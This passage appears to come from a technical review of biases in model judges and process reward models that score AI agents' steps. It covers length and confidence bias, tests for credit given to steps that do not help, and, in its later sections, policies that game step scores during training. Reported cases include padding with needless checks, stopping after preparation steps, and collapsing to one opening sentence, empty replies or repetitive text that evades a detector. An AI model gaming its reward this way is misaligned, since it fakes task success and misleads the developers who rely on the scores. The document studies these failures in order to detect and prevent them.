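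### Longer answers and longer trajectories

Agents can lengthen a trajectory by adding actions as well as words. *BabelJudge* (2026) defines trajectory-length bias as a preference for longer trajectories, whether or not the extra steps add value, and proposes to measure it by padding trajectories with more steps. Most available measurements of length bias concern single answers.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and found a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. But newer judges aren't necessarily less biased. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests and counted how many verdicts changed beyond the number expected by chance. The average was 8.7 per 100 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median of five judges from 2026. Both results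 make sense if most of the improvement comes from avoiding very small models.

Reward models trained on human preferences can be biased toward either longer or shorter answers. In *One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five models that score whole answers. For grade-school math problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a wordier version of that correct answer, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

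The oldest of the five models, based on DeBERTa, preferred the correct answer much more often when it was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length, which apparently overcorrected.

Results for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, also show why researchers need paired edits. Its rewards rose with length across a varied set of answers (rank correlation 0.267), perhaps because the longer answers were better, but it was among the models that penalised extra words when the answer stayed the same. The difference between comparing varied answers and adding words to the same answer also helped explain the conflicting results on length in PRMs.

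### Do judges reward confident wording?

Confidence is a plausible source of spurious credit because confident answers are more often right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' answers were wrong 64.0% of the time when they contained a hedge and 40.2% of the time when they didn't. But 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and using hedges to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A scorer that learned to prefer unhedged answers would rely on a real but weak signal.

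Fein and colleagues tested this preference with two versions of the same answer, one stating it directly and the other opening with an admission of uncertainty. If an answer is wrong, a good reward model should prefer the hedged version. All five models preferred the direct version. When the correct answer was hedged and the incorrect one was not, the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average.

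*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compared model judges' verdicts on answers with plain, confident and hedged wording. GPT-4o added phrases such as "very confidently" or "I'm not sure" to existing answers, and human annotators checked the results. Each judge received a reference answer, so it didn't have to rely on tone. The table gives the share of 844 correct answers, all written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted.

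| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

No judge accepted more answers with confident wording than with plain wording, so leaving out "I'm not sure" helps more than adding "certainly". GPT-4-turbo was an exception and slightly favoured hedged answers. GPT-4o lost 19 percentage points on hedged answers in this set but only 6.6 on correct answers from another system, so the size of the penalty also depends on the answers.

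Some of the hedges changed more than tone. One answer opened with a disclaimer that it could not provide a definitive answer, which a strict judge might reasonably treat as a failure to answer. Human judges were still about as accurate on hedged answers (87.0%) as on plain and confident ones (87.3%), although each group judged only 100 answers.

Wording has more influence when the answers are close in quality. Llama-3-70B, which lost only 3 points on hedged answers in the table, chose GPT-4o's outputs over GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after hedges were added to GPT-4o's outputs. In many of these pairs both outputs could be correct or both wrong, so correctness didn't decide the comparison. Attempts by a single policy at the same task will often be similarly close.

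*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) did find an advantage for assertive wording. With ordinary judges, making one of two candidate answers more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by about 0.04 to 0.11. The shift was 0.08 to 0.14 with a procedure that scored qualities such as fluency and authority, and at most 0.02 with the most resistant procedure. The two studies may disagree because rewriting an answer in a more assertive tone could sound more natural than inserting "very confidently".

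All of these tests concern answers, but an agent's confident sentence comes with an action and a tool output that the judge could check. Even so, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that a web agent's narration can sway a judge when the actions are unchanged, and that telling the judge to rely on observed evidence only reduces the effect.

### Removing a bias from inside the scorer

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the bias against hedging without retraining the reward models. A reward model converts an answer into a list of numbers, $h$, and computes the reward from it. They averaged $h$ over hedged answers and over direct ones, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from every new answer before computing the reward:

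$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

With $\alpha=1$, the correction removes the entire component of $h$ along $p$. It greatly reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models, while average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. After the correction, models still preferred direct wording where they ranked the plain answers correctly, but now preferred the hedged version where they ranked them wrongly.

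The same method also reduced the average correlation between reward and length, from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute value, when the reward models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem. The accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the correlation with length had done little harm to accuracy in this setting.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues appended a confidence rating of low, medium or high to correct answers and checked which rating each reward model scored highest. A good model should give its top score to high confidence when it can identify the correct answer, and to lower confidence when it can't. The table gives the correlation between the rating each model scored highest and its success at identifying the answer, before and after removing the directions for the three ratings.

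| Reward model | No correction | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the first model but cut it by more than half for the other two, whose preferences about confidence had been more informative. A developer would therefore have to tune $\alpha$ separately for each model. The method also failed for the tendency to agree with the user, because it reduced agreement with right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

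### What judges are good for

Developers use model judges mainly because many tasks have no simpler test of success. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that operate software through its graphical interface, on tasks that typically take 50 to 200 steps. Some of these tasks leave evidence that a program can check, such as a web address or a completed database transaction. Where no such check exists, developers can use a model judge or train a reward model. Hu and colleagues describe a tension between reliability and scale that leads developers to combine several kinds of reward.

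A strong judge can be biased and still be right most of the time. In the 2024 study of uncertainty, GPT-4o also chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. It chose correctly 93.3% of the time with plain wording and 88.3% when only the correct response contained a hedge. A judge that picks steps involving the right file 90% of the time, as in He and colleagues' results, can also direct a human reviewer to a relevant part of a long log.

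*trajectory-judge* (2026) describes earlier research in which several groups compared judges of agent trajectories with benchmark outcomes or human labels. It reports that a judge that acts as an agent and inspects intermediate work outperforms an ordinary model judge. Such a judge can open the file that the agent claims to have edited, or query the database that it claims to have updated.

A judge can check the evidence and still not follow it. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had to move 200 rows of data to another database. The judge, which could inspect the result, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the run 0.99. When its input also included a false warning from a supposed expert, the judge again confirmed all 200 rows but scored the run 0.70 and marked it as failed.

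Checking claims against tool outputs can expose an agent that reports a passing test when the test failed, but that is a different problem from spurious credit. In the coding example, the second test run passed and the agent reported it truthfully. A judge that checked the output would find every claim about that step correct and could still credit the step for a success that was already certain.

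## How can credit without causal effect be detected?

Showing that a score contains spurious credit requires showing that the scorer gives more credit because a feature is present and that the feature does not help the policy succeed. Tests that use little compute can only suggest the first. Establishing both requires running the policy again, usually many times.

### Comparing scores in existing trajectories

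The easiest test uses only existing trajectories and compares the average score of steps that have a feature with the average score of steps that don't. In *RATE*, a study of reward models that score whole answers, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) call this the naive method because it counts every other difference between the two groups as an effect of the feature.

Task difficulty alone can produce a large gap. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented trajectories, a useless final check appeared mostly on easy tasks. A scorer that ignored the check and gave 0.9 on every easy task and 0.3 on every hard one would still give trajectories with the check a higher average score.

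| Comparison | Mean score with the check | Mean score without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Successes only | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Failures only | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Easy tasks only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Hard tasks only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Holding correctness constant removes less than a third of the gap, because successes with the check still come mostly from easy tasks. Comparing several attempts at the same task is the simplest way to hold difficulty constant. Correctness must also be held constant, because a good scorer should prefer correct steps and the feature may be more common among them.

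Attempts at the same task can still differ in other ways. For example, a policy might restate the goal more often when it has understood the problem, and the scorer might respond to some other sign of that understanding. A gap that remains after both controls is a good reason to test the feature further, but it doesn't show that the scorer responds to the feature.

Researchers can also look for possibly inert steps in existing trajectories. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded small reasoning models for sentences that were faithful to a given context, and the models learned to write correct sentences that added nothing. The method flags a sentence as redundant if the scorer accepts it and a second model rates its meaning as close enough to that of an earlier sentence. This takes little compute, but in a coding agent's trajectory it would flag a repeated test run as readily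 when the code had changed in between as when it hadn't.

### Paired edits and the second rewrite

A paired-edit test changes one feature of an attempt and compares the scores of the two versions, so both scores are for the same attempt at the same task. Tiwari and colleagues used such edits to show that wordiness hardly affects two PRMs' scores. However, a language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others as well.

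Reber and colleagues used film reviews to show how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite these reviews to begin with a consonant. A review's first letter shouldn't affect its reward, so the correct estimate of its effect is about zero. But GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, so someone comparing only those scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

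Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, putting the feature back, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review began with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, as it should be.

For an answer $y$ that has the feature, let $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ be a rewrite without it and $\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)$ a rewrite of that rewrite with the feature restored. If $R$ is the reward, the estimate is

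$$\delta = R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

If an answer lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The estimate is again the reward for the version with the feature minus the reward for the version without it. Reber and colleagues average the two groups separately because removing a feature may affect the reward differently than adding one. The average for answers that originally lacked the feature is more relevant to training, where the concern is that a policy will add the feature.

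As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. For widely used reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than the double rewrite did, and they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

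The method assumes that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the feature. Both assumptions could fail for step scores. A model may supply a missing justification when it makes a mathematical step wordier, or drop a necessary condition when it makes one terser, so the estimate for length would include a real difference in quality. The effects may also not add, because step scores between 0 and 1 cannot rise past 1. If fixing the typos has already brought a step to 0.98, adding the feature can raise its score by at most 0.02.

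Reber and colleagues didn't test PRMs, but their check for unintended changes would also work on PRMs. It compares the score of the original with that of the second rewrite, which should have the same feature and therefore the same score. For the film review, the two scores differ by 2 points, entirely because of things the rewriting wasn't meant to change.

Even when an edit changes nothing but the feature being tested, a change in score shows only that the scorer responds to that feature. Restating the goal, for example, deserves a higher score if it helps an agent stay on task.

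### Inserting a step that should change nothing

Testers can also insert a step that they have good reason to think is inert. Shihab and colleagues added redundant steps to mathematics solutions and measured both inflation, the average rise in score, and the weakening of the correlation between score and correctness. Adding 0.1 to every score causes inflation but leaves the correlation unchanged, while shuffling the scores among solutions can weaken the correlation without raising the average. A scorer that inflates every score equally would still rank finished solutions correctly, but a policy trained on its scores would be rewarded for adding the step.

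Nearly all the solutions with extra steps kept the same answer, but largely because the experimenters copied the rest of the solution. If the policy had to write the rest itself after the inserted step, it might take a different route, so the unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step has no effect.

Rerunning a passing test on unchanged code is a stronger candidate for a step with no causal effect, provided the test is reliable and leaves no files behind. It could still affect the outcome a little by lengthening the input or using up one of a limited number of turns.

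The score that an inert step ought to get depends on what the scorer is supposed to estimate:

| The score is meant to be | Correct result for an inert step | Sign of a bias |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that the step is correct | High, if the step is correct | A higher score than equally correct steps without the feature |
| The chance of eventual success | The same score as the prefix before it | A rise |
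| The change in the chance of success | Zero | A positive score |

A correctness score can therefore pass this test and still cause problems when training adds up the scores as credit. Testers should also compare the total reward with and without the inserted step, combining scores by the same rule that training uses.

The experiment also needs a control insertion. If the inserted step is a repeated test, the control could be a harmless command of similar length, such as printing the date. If both commands raise the total score by the same amount, the scorer rewards any additional step. If the repeated test raises it more, the scorer probably favours steps that look like the work of successful agents. Testers could also insert text unrelated to the task, since *Stop Summation* (2025) found that a PRM gave high rewards to responses such as "Thank you" during training.

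### Replacing a step and running the agent again

The only way to find out whether a step affects the outcome is to start new runs from the same prefix, some with the original step and some with a replacement. This requires careful control, as in the replay experiments He and colleagues ran with a coding agent. Before each run, they restored the repository and fixed settings such as the time zone and terminal width. They kept the message telling the agent to continue identical in every run, because any difference would be a second change. When they substituted an action, they executed it and used its real output, since an invented output would have changed what the agent observed as well as what it did.

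When the agent chooses the same action every time it continues from a prefix, its own behaviour provides no alternative to compare that action with. He and colleagues therefore sometimes had to substitute a different action. In a small probe of ten points in three trajectories, the agent varied its action at five points.

The main obstacle is the number of runs. Suppose the policy succeeds with probability $p$, and the tester runs it $n$ times with the original step and $n$ times with the replacement. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

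$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With eight reruns per arm and success near 50%, this is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ in 80% of experiments, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

reruns per arm. He and colleagues completed 1,901 continuations in 12.7 hours, or about 150 an hour, which gives an idea of the time involved.

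| Effect to detect, with success near 50% | Reruns per arm | Time for one step at 150 runs an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | about 25 | 20 minutes |
| 20 points | about 100 | 1.3 hours |
| 10 points | about 390 | 5 hours |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | 21 hours |

Testing every step of a 20-step trajectory for 5-point effects would take about two and a half weeks at this rate. These agents only had to find the relevant files, so a full software repair would take longer.

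### What the replay experiment found

He and colleagues ran eight continuations from each of 190 prefixes, taken from 38 tasks. That makes 1,520 continuations, so the total of 1,901 must include other runs, presumably those with substituted actions. None of the 190 estimated effects was significant after a correction for multiple tests that limited the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. For only one effect to be significant, its p-value would have had to be below about 0.0005, or a difference of roughly 3.5 standard errors.

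Their outcome measure was the share of target files that the agent found, which varies less between runs than a binary outcome with a 50% success rate, but the estimates were still too coarse. In about half of the cases, all eight continuations gave the same result. In the rest, the reported average implies a standard error of about 0.13, so a single effect would have had to be around 0.46 to remain significant after the correction. The estimates also came from five evenly spaced points in each trajectory, so each one usually covers several steps.

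These results don't show that the steps had no effect. With a standard error of 0.25, an estimate of zero has a 95% interval from −0.49 to +0.49, so a step that raised success from 50% to 70% could easily go undetected. Eight identical results aren't conclusive either, because an agent that succeeds eight times out of eight could still have a failure rate of up to 31% at the usual 95% bound. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as a limit on what replay can feasibly measure.

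To show that a step is inert, a tester must first choose the largest effect that counts as negligible, say 5 percentage points either way, and then show that the plausible range for the step's effect lies within that margin. With success near 50%, this takes about 1,710 reruns per arm for an 80% chance of a clear answer, even if the true effect is zero. That is slightly more than it takes to detect a 5-point effect.

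Noisy estimates are also a poor standard for judging a scorer. Suppose the true effects of steps have a standard deviation of 0.10 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.25. Even scores that exactly matched the true effects would then have a correlation of only 0.37 with the estimates. In He et al.'s study, the model judge and the replay estimates disagreed about the most important step in 68 of 70 attempts. He et al. at first counted this as support for their criticism of judges, but withdrew that reading because so noisy a reference would disagree with almost any judge.

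### Testing a feature instead of a single step

Noise is much less of a problem when testing a type of step, such as restating the goal, than when testing a single step. A tester can take 1,570 trajectories that each contain a restated goal, run the policy once from each prefix with the restatement and once without it, and average the differences. This estimates how much restating the goal helps on average, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, the same as for 1,570 reruns per arm on one step. Testing each of the 1,570 restatements separately with the same precision would take about 4.9 million runs.

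The same reasoning applies to estimates that are individually useless. If 190 independent estimates each have a standard error of 0.25, their average has a standard error of about 0.018. The estimates from He and colleagues can't be averaged this way, because they concern different kinds of steps and several come from each task. But we could learn something about repeated tests or restated goals from an experiment of about that size.

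An average can hide opposite effects. If restating the goal adds 10 points in long trajectories and subtracts 10 in equally many short ones, the average effect is zero although the step matters in both. The tester should therefore choose a few groups in advance, such as short and long trajectories, and have enough runs for each. The choice of tasks also matters. He et al. found that how much replays varied depended mostly on the task and hardly at all on the step's position or the tool. Their agent found all the target files in 94% of tasks, and when success is almost certain anyway, few steps can make it more likely.

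### Step effects estimated from failed attempts

Two recent methods, both designed to explain failures, estimate which steps affect an agent's outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) returns to each step of a failed attempt and lets the same policy choose again from there. Shah notes that the best methods on Who&When, a benchmark for finding the step at fault, identified that step only about 14% of the time.

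Rerunning an attempt from one step also reruns every later step, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose an agent's first step doesn't matter, its second is a decision that goes wrong 30% of the time, and its third carries out the decision. In the attempt being examined, the decision was wrong and the attempt failed. Rerunning from either the first or the second step lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, because the agent makes the decision again in both cases, so the first step appears to matter as much as the decision. Rerunning from the third step leaves the failure rate at 100%, because the wrong decision is already made.

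Shah blames the last step from which rerunning still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision. The increments that He and colleagues define also single out the decision, because the chance of success stays at 70% across the first step and falls to zero at the second.

For steps that cause a failure only in combination, Shah uses Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over many choices of which other steps to keep. In an artificial example, the two jointly responsible steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the irrelevant step received about zero. All the tests against a known answer used artificial examples, and the method does not cover tools with real side effects.

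Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, replace the step with a correction. A language model proposes three corrected versions of a step in a failed attempt, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. They report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%, across mathematics, programming, question answering and medical browsing. (The total is approximate, because the passes and failures listed for the programming benchmark add up to more than its number of tasks.)

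This measure works well for finding repairs but less well for identifying causes. If each continuation had a 30% chance of success no matter what replaced the step, at least one of three would succeed 66% of the time, so a step with no effect would usually count as responsible. On the browsing tasks, a model predicted the new outcome without rerunning the agent. A manual audit confirmed 86% to 91% of these repairs.

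The model proposing corrections also had the correct answer for reference, with instructions not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of failures repaired on SealQA Hard, a question-answering benchmark, fell by 21 percentage points from 21.9%. This suggests that some of the corrections contained the answer. Such a correction can make a failed attempt succeed even if the original step did not cause the failure.

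Neither method directly provides a reference for spurious credit, which mostly goes to steps in successful attempts. To test such a step, the tester has to replace it with a neutral one and check whether success becomes less likely. Shah's calculation could in principle use success as its outcome, but the published tests concern failures.

### A complete test for restated goals

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a scorer gives a coding agent spurious credit for restating the goal. The developer selects 1,600 tasks that the agent solves about half the time and takes one prefix from each, ending just before a message in which the agent might restate the goal. The agent restated the goal in about half of these messages.

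A rewriting model then produces three versions of each message, all followed by the same action. One contains a faithful one-sentence restatement of the goal. The control version replaces this with a true but uninformative sentence of the same length, such as a remark that the last command has finished. The bare version has neither sentence. As in Reber and colleagues' work, every version is a rewrite, so none keeps the agent's original wording. A person checks in a sample that the restatement adds no hint about where the bug is.

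The scorer rates the edited message in each version. If it is a model judge, it receives nothing that comes after the message, since later steps can shift a judge's verdict. The agent then continues once from each version, and hidden tests decide whether it succeeds. Here are some invented results:

| Version | Mean score of the message | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.62 | 50.0% |
| Neutral sentence | 0.64 | 49.5% |
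| Restated goal | 0.74 | 50.5% |

The restatement scores 0.12 higher than the bare message. The neutral sentence accounts for 0.02 of that increase, and restating the goal accounts for the other 0.10. The success rate is 1 percentage point higher with the restatement than with the neutral sentence (95% interval: −2.5 to +4.5 points). If the developer had decided beforehand to ignore effects below 5 points, this result would show spurious credit. If the PRM is supposed to estimate the chance of success, the 0.10 increase in score means a predicted benefit of 10 points, more than twice the largest plausible benefit.

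Other combinations of results would lead to different conclusions:

| Score: restatement minus neutral sentence | Success: restatement minus neutral sentence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly positive | Interval within the margin around zero | Spurious credit for restating the goal |
| Clearly positive | Clearly positive | At least some of the credit is deserved |
| Clearly positive | Interval extends beyond the margin and includes zero | Undecided; more runs needed |
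| About zero, but both score above the bare version | Within the margin, also against the bare version | Spurious credit for any added sentence |
| About zero | Clearly positive | The scorer overlooks a useful step |

The test takes 4,800 continuations, or 32 hours at He and colleagues' rate, and longer if the agent has to fix the bugs as well as find the files. Scoring the messages takes very little time by comparison, so a developer can compare scores for dozens of features first and generate new runs only for those where the scores clearly differ. The outcome result applies only to the agent that produced the continuations, and further training can change how much that agent depends on the restatement.

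## How does a policy learn to game the step scores?

When a developer uses step scores as rewards, the policy can learn to produce steps that score well without helping it succeed. For example, if the scorer gives more reward to attempts that restate the goal, each update makes the policy more likely to restate it in the next round. The scorer stays the same, so the cycle repeats. If the measured reward rises but the policy gets no better at the task, this is reward hacking.

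How fast a habit spreads depends on how common it already is. Suppose the policy restates the goal with probability $p$ and earns $b$ more reward when it does. If a single setting controls the log-odds of restating, each update raises that setting in proportion to

$$p(1-p)\,b$$

The push toward a habit is about 25 times stronger when the habit appears in half of all attempts than when it appears in 1% of them. GRPO gives no advantage to a habit that appears in every attempt, because every attempt in the group receives the same extra reward.

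### How the link with success breaks

In the earlier example of 1,000 invented trajectories, a useless final check appeared mostly on easy tasks. Suppose a scorer has learned only that trajectories succeed 81% of the time with the check and 46% without it, and uses those rates as its scores. Training a policy on these scores makes the check more common, especially on hard tasks, where it was rare.

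| Stage of training | Easy tasks with the check | Hard tasks with the check | Success with the check | Success without it | Mean score | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20% | 81% | 46% | 0.66 | 66% |
| Midway | 90% | 60% | 72% | 46% | 0.74 | 66% |
| End | 100% | 100% | 66% | – | 0.81 | 66% |

At the start, the mean score equals the success rate. By the end, it is 15 points above the success rate, although no trajectory has become more or less likely to succeed. If turns were limited and the checks used them up, the success rate would fall while the score rose.

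Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several versions. In the causal version, the measure accompanies the goal without causing it, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. In the example, the check stops being a sign of an easy task once the reward trains the policy to check on every task.

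### What each rule for combining scores pays for

How a policy exploits step scores depends on how training combines them. Suppose a step that looks useful earns 0.2, a doubtful step earns 0.1 and a wrong step earns 0. Solving the task may also earn an outcome reward of 1. One attempt solves the task in four steps, one of them doubtful. A second takes two good steps and a wrong one, then adds ten needless checks and fails. A third consists of a single opening sentence.

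| Reward | Solves the task | Fails, with ten needless checks | Opening sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.70 | 2.40 | 0.20 |
| Sum plus outcome reward | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Minimum plus outcome reward | 1.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.20 |
| Average plus outcome reward | 1.175 | 0.185 | 0.20 |

When the step scores are summed, the ten checks earn 2.0, twice as much as solving the task, so the successful attempt doesn't score highest even with the outcome reward. Taking the minimum step score removes any gain from padding but favours solutions with fewer steps, because each further step is another chance of a low score. If each honest step has a 95% chance of a high score, independently of the others, a ten-step solution has only a 60% chance of avoiding a low one.

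The outcome reward corrects the ranking under the minimum and the average only if some attempts solve the task. If the policy never solves it, the opening sentence alone still ranks highest under both rules.

### Preparing without solving

*Stop Summation* reports what happens in mathematics when training adds up the step scores. The paper trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to reward several policies. One failed attempt at a problem about rotating a complex number had three preparation steps and six solution steps. The table shows the PRM's scores and the advantages they produce, leaving out the comparison with other attempts. The last column uses PURE, the paper's own method.

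| Step | PRM score | Advantage with summed scores | Advantage with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, preparation | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, preparation | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, preparation | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
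| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

With summed scores, a step's advantage is its own score plus all later ones. The three preparation steps get positive advantages although the attempt failed, and all six solution steps get negative ones, including two that the PRM scored highly. The policy therefore learns to write preparation steps instead of solving the problem. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at iteration 25 (an iteration is one round of sampling and updating). By iteration 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

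PURE replaces each score $r_i$ with a weighted version before adding them up:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The lowest scores get the largest weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, only the lowest score counts. Every step up to and including the worst one then receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. The table uses $T=1$, so the other scores still have some influence, but every step of the failed attempt still gets a negative advantage, and the first wrong step gets the most negative one. The experiments used $T=0.1$.

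With this change, the same PRM could train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for more than 200 iterations without collapse. The paper reports an average accuracy of 49.3% for the best checkpoint, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. But the five benchmark scores it lists average 48.3%, so the two methods tied. Combining PRM rewards with correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, which has only 40 problems and where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by about half a point.

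Summing step scores can favour a wrong attempt even if a careful annotator labelled the steps, since a long wrong solution may contain more good steps than a short right one. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in about 84,000 existing trajectories on 5,750 general knowledge questions. Each step had a label of +1 or −1, and a correct answer earned a further 1. Of all trajectories, 7.4% had the highest total for their question and were correct, while another 3.2% had the highest total but were wrong, so about 30% of the top-scoring trajectories ended in a wrong answer.

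Another 44.8% were correct but didn't have the highest total. Forbes and colleagues also count these as evidence of a hacking incentive, but many may have lost to a correct solution with more steps. That would be an incentive to write longer solutions, not wrong ones.

The simplest correction from Forbes and colleagues subtracts a trajectory's average step reward from each of its step rewards. The step rewards then add up to zero, so the trajectory's total reward equals its outcome reward. The correction left no misranked trajectories in their data, which was almost inevitable because the step scores no longer affect the ranking. The scores can still shift credit between steps of the same trajectory. Forbes and colleagues trained no policy, so their figures describe an incentive to game the step scores but don't show how a policy would respond to it.

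### Saying as little as possible

In *Stop Summation*, taking the minimum of the step scores delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When the process reward model (PRM) was the only source of reward, the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B was stable until iteration 270. The PRM reward then climbed, accuracy dropped sharply, and the policy gave irrelevant or empty replies. This PRM scores each step without any information about what follows, so an error-free polite remark gets a high score even if the reply ends there.

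Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024. Their reward was the lowest step score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Within 100 iterations, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. In every attempt, the policy wrote only the same sentence, which said that it would solve the problem step by step.

Once every attempt is identical, all advantages are zero, so GRPO can't move the policy out of the collapse. The exploit fits the causal version of Goodhart's law, because many good solutions open with an announcement like this one, which contributes nothing to them. An empty reply is a different kind of failure, because it doesn't accompany success. The PRM's training data probably contained no such replies, so the PRM had no basis for scoring them low.

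Gadetsky and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on the PRM's training labels. They compared two PRMs as rewards in PURE. Both had the same base model and training solutions, but one learned from the human labels in PRM800K and the other learned without labels, from a language model's probabilities.

| Policy | PRM trained on human labels | PRM trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed around iteration 30; empty replies | Hacked around iteration 100; one correct step, then stopped |
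| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed before iteration 50 | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |

In one example from Qwen2.5-7B, the problem was to find the sum of the solutions to $|2n-7|=3$. The policy wrote the two cases, $2n-7=3$ and $2n-7=-3$, and stopped without solving either. The PRM trained without labels scored this 0.99, and the other printed examples scored between 0.94 and 0.99. These scores are accurate as measures of correctness, but the training run used them to measure success.

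To find the cause of this difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised method. The policy stopped giving empty replies and instead wrote its complete solution as one long step. The example printed in the paper reaches the right answer. This suggests that the labels determine the kind of exploit more than the training method does, although the comparison covers only one policy.

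These results conflict with *Stop Summation* on two points. *Stop Summation* calls hacking inevitable when the PRM is the only reward, but two of the three policies here completed training without hacking, in runs about twice as long as the 270 iterations after which hacking began in that paper. The paper also recommends providing correct answers for a tenth of the problems as a practical fix. In the experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues, adding these answers didn't reliably delay hacking, and with the supervised PRM, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy collapsed earlier with the answers than without them.

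A bad habit can also earn reward when it appears in solutions that reach the right answer. *Stop Summation* describes another run, which doubled the weight of the process rewards while still rewarding correct answers. At iteration 361, the answer checker accepted some long and highly repetitive solutions because they ended in the right answer. By iteration 365, training had collapsed. Withholding the outcome reward from solutions that a detector flagged as repetitive helped little, because the policy learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

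### Splitting and merging steps

A policy can also change its score by dividing the same reasoning differently. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a mathematics policy with a generative PRM, which writes out a verdict on each step and then a final verdict on the solution. One of their rewards was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

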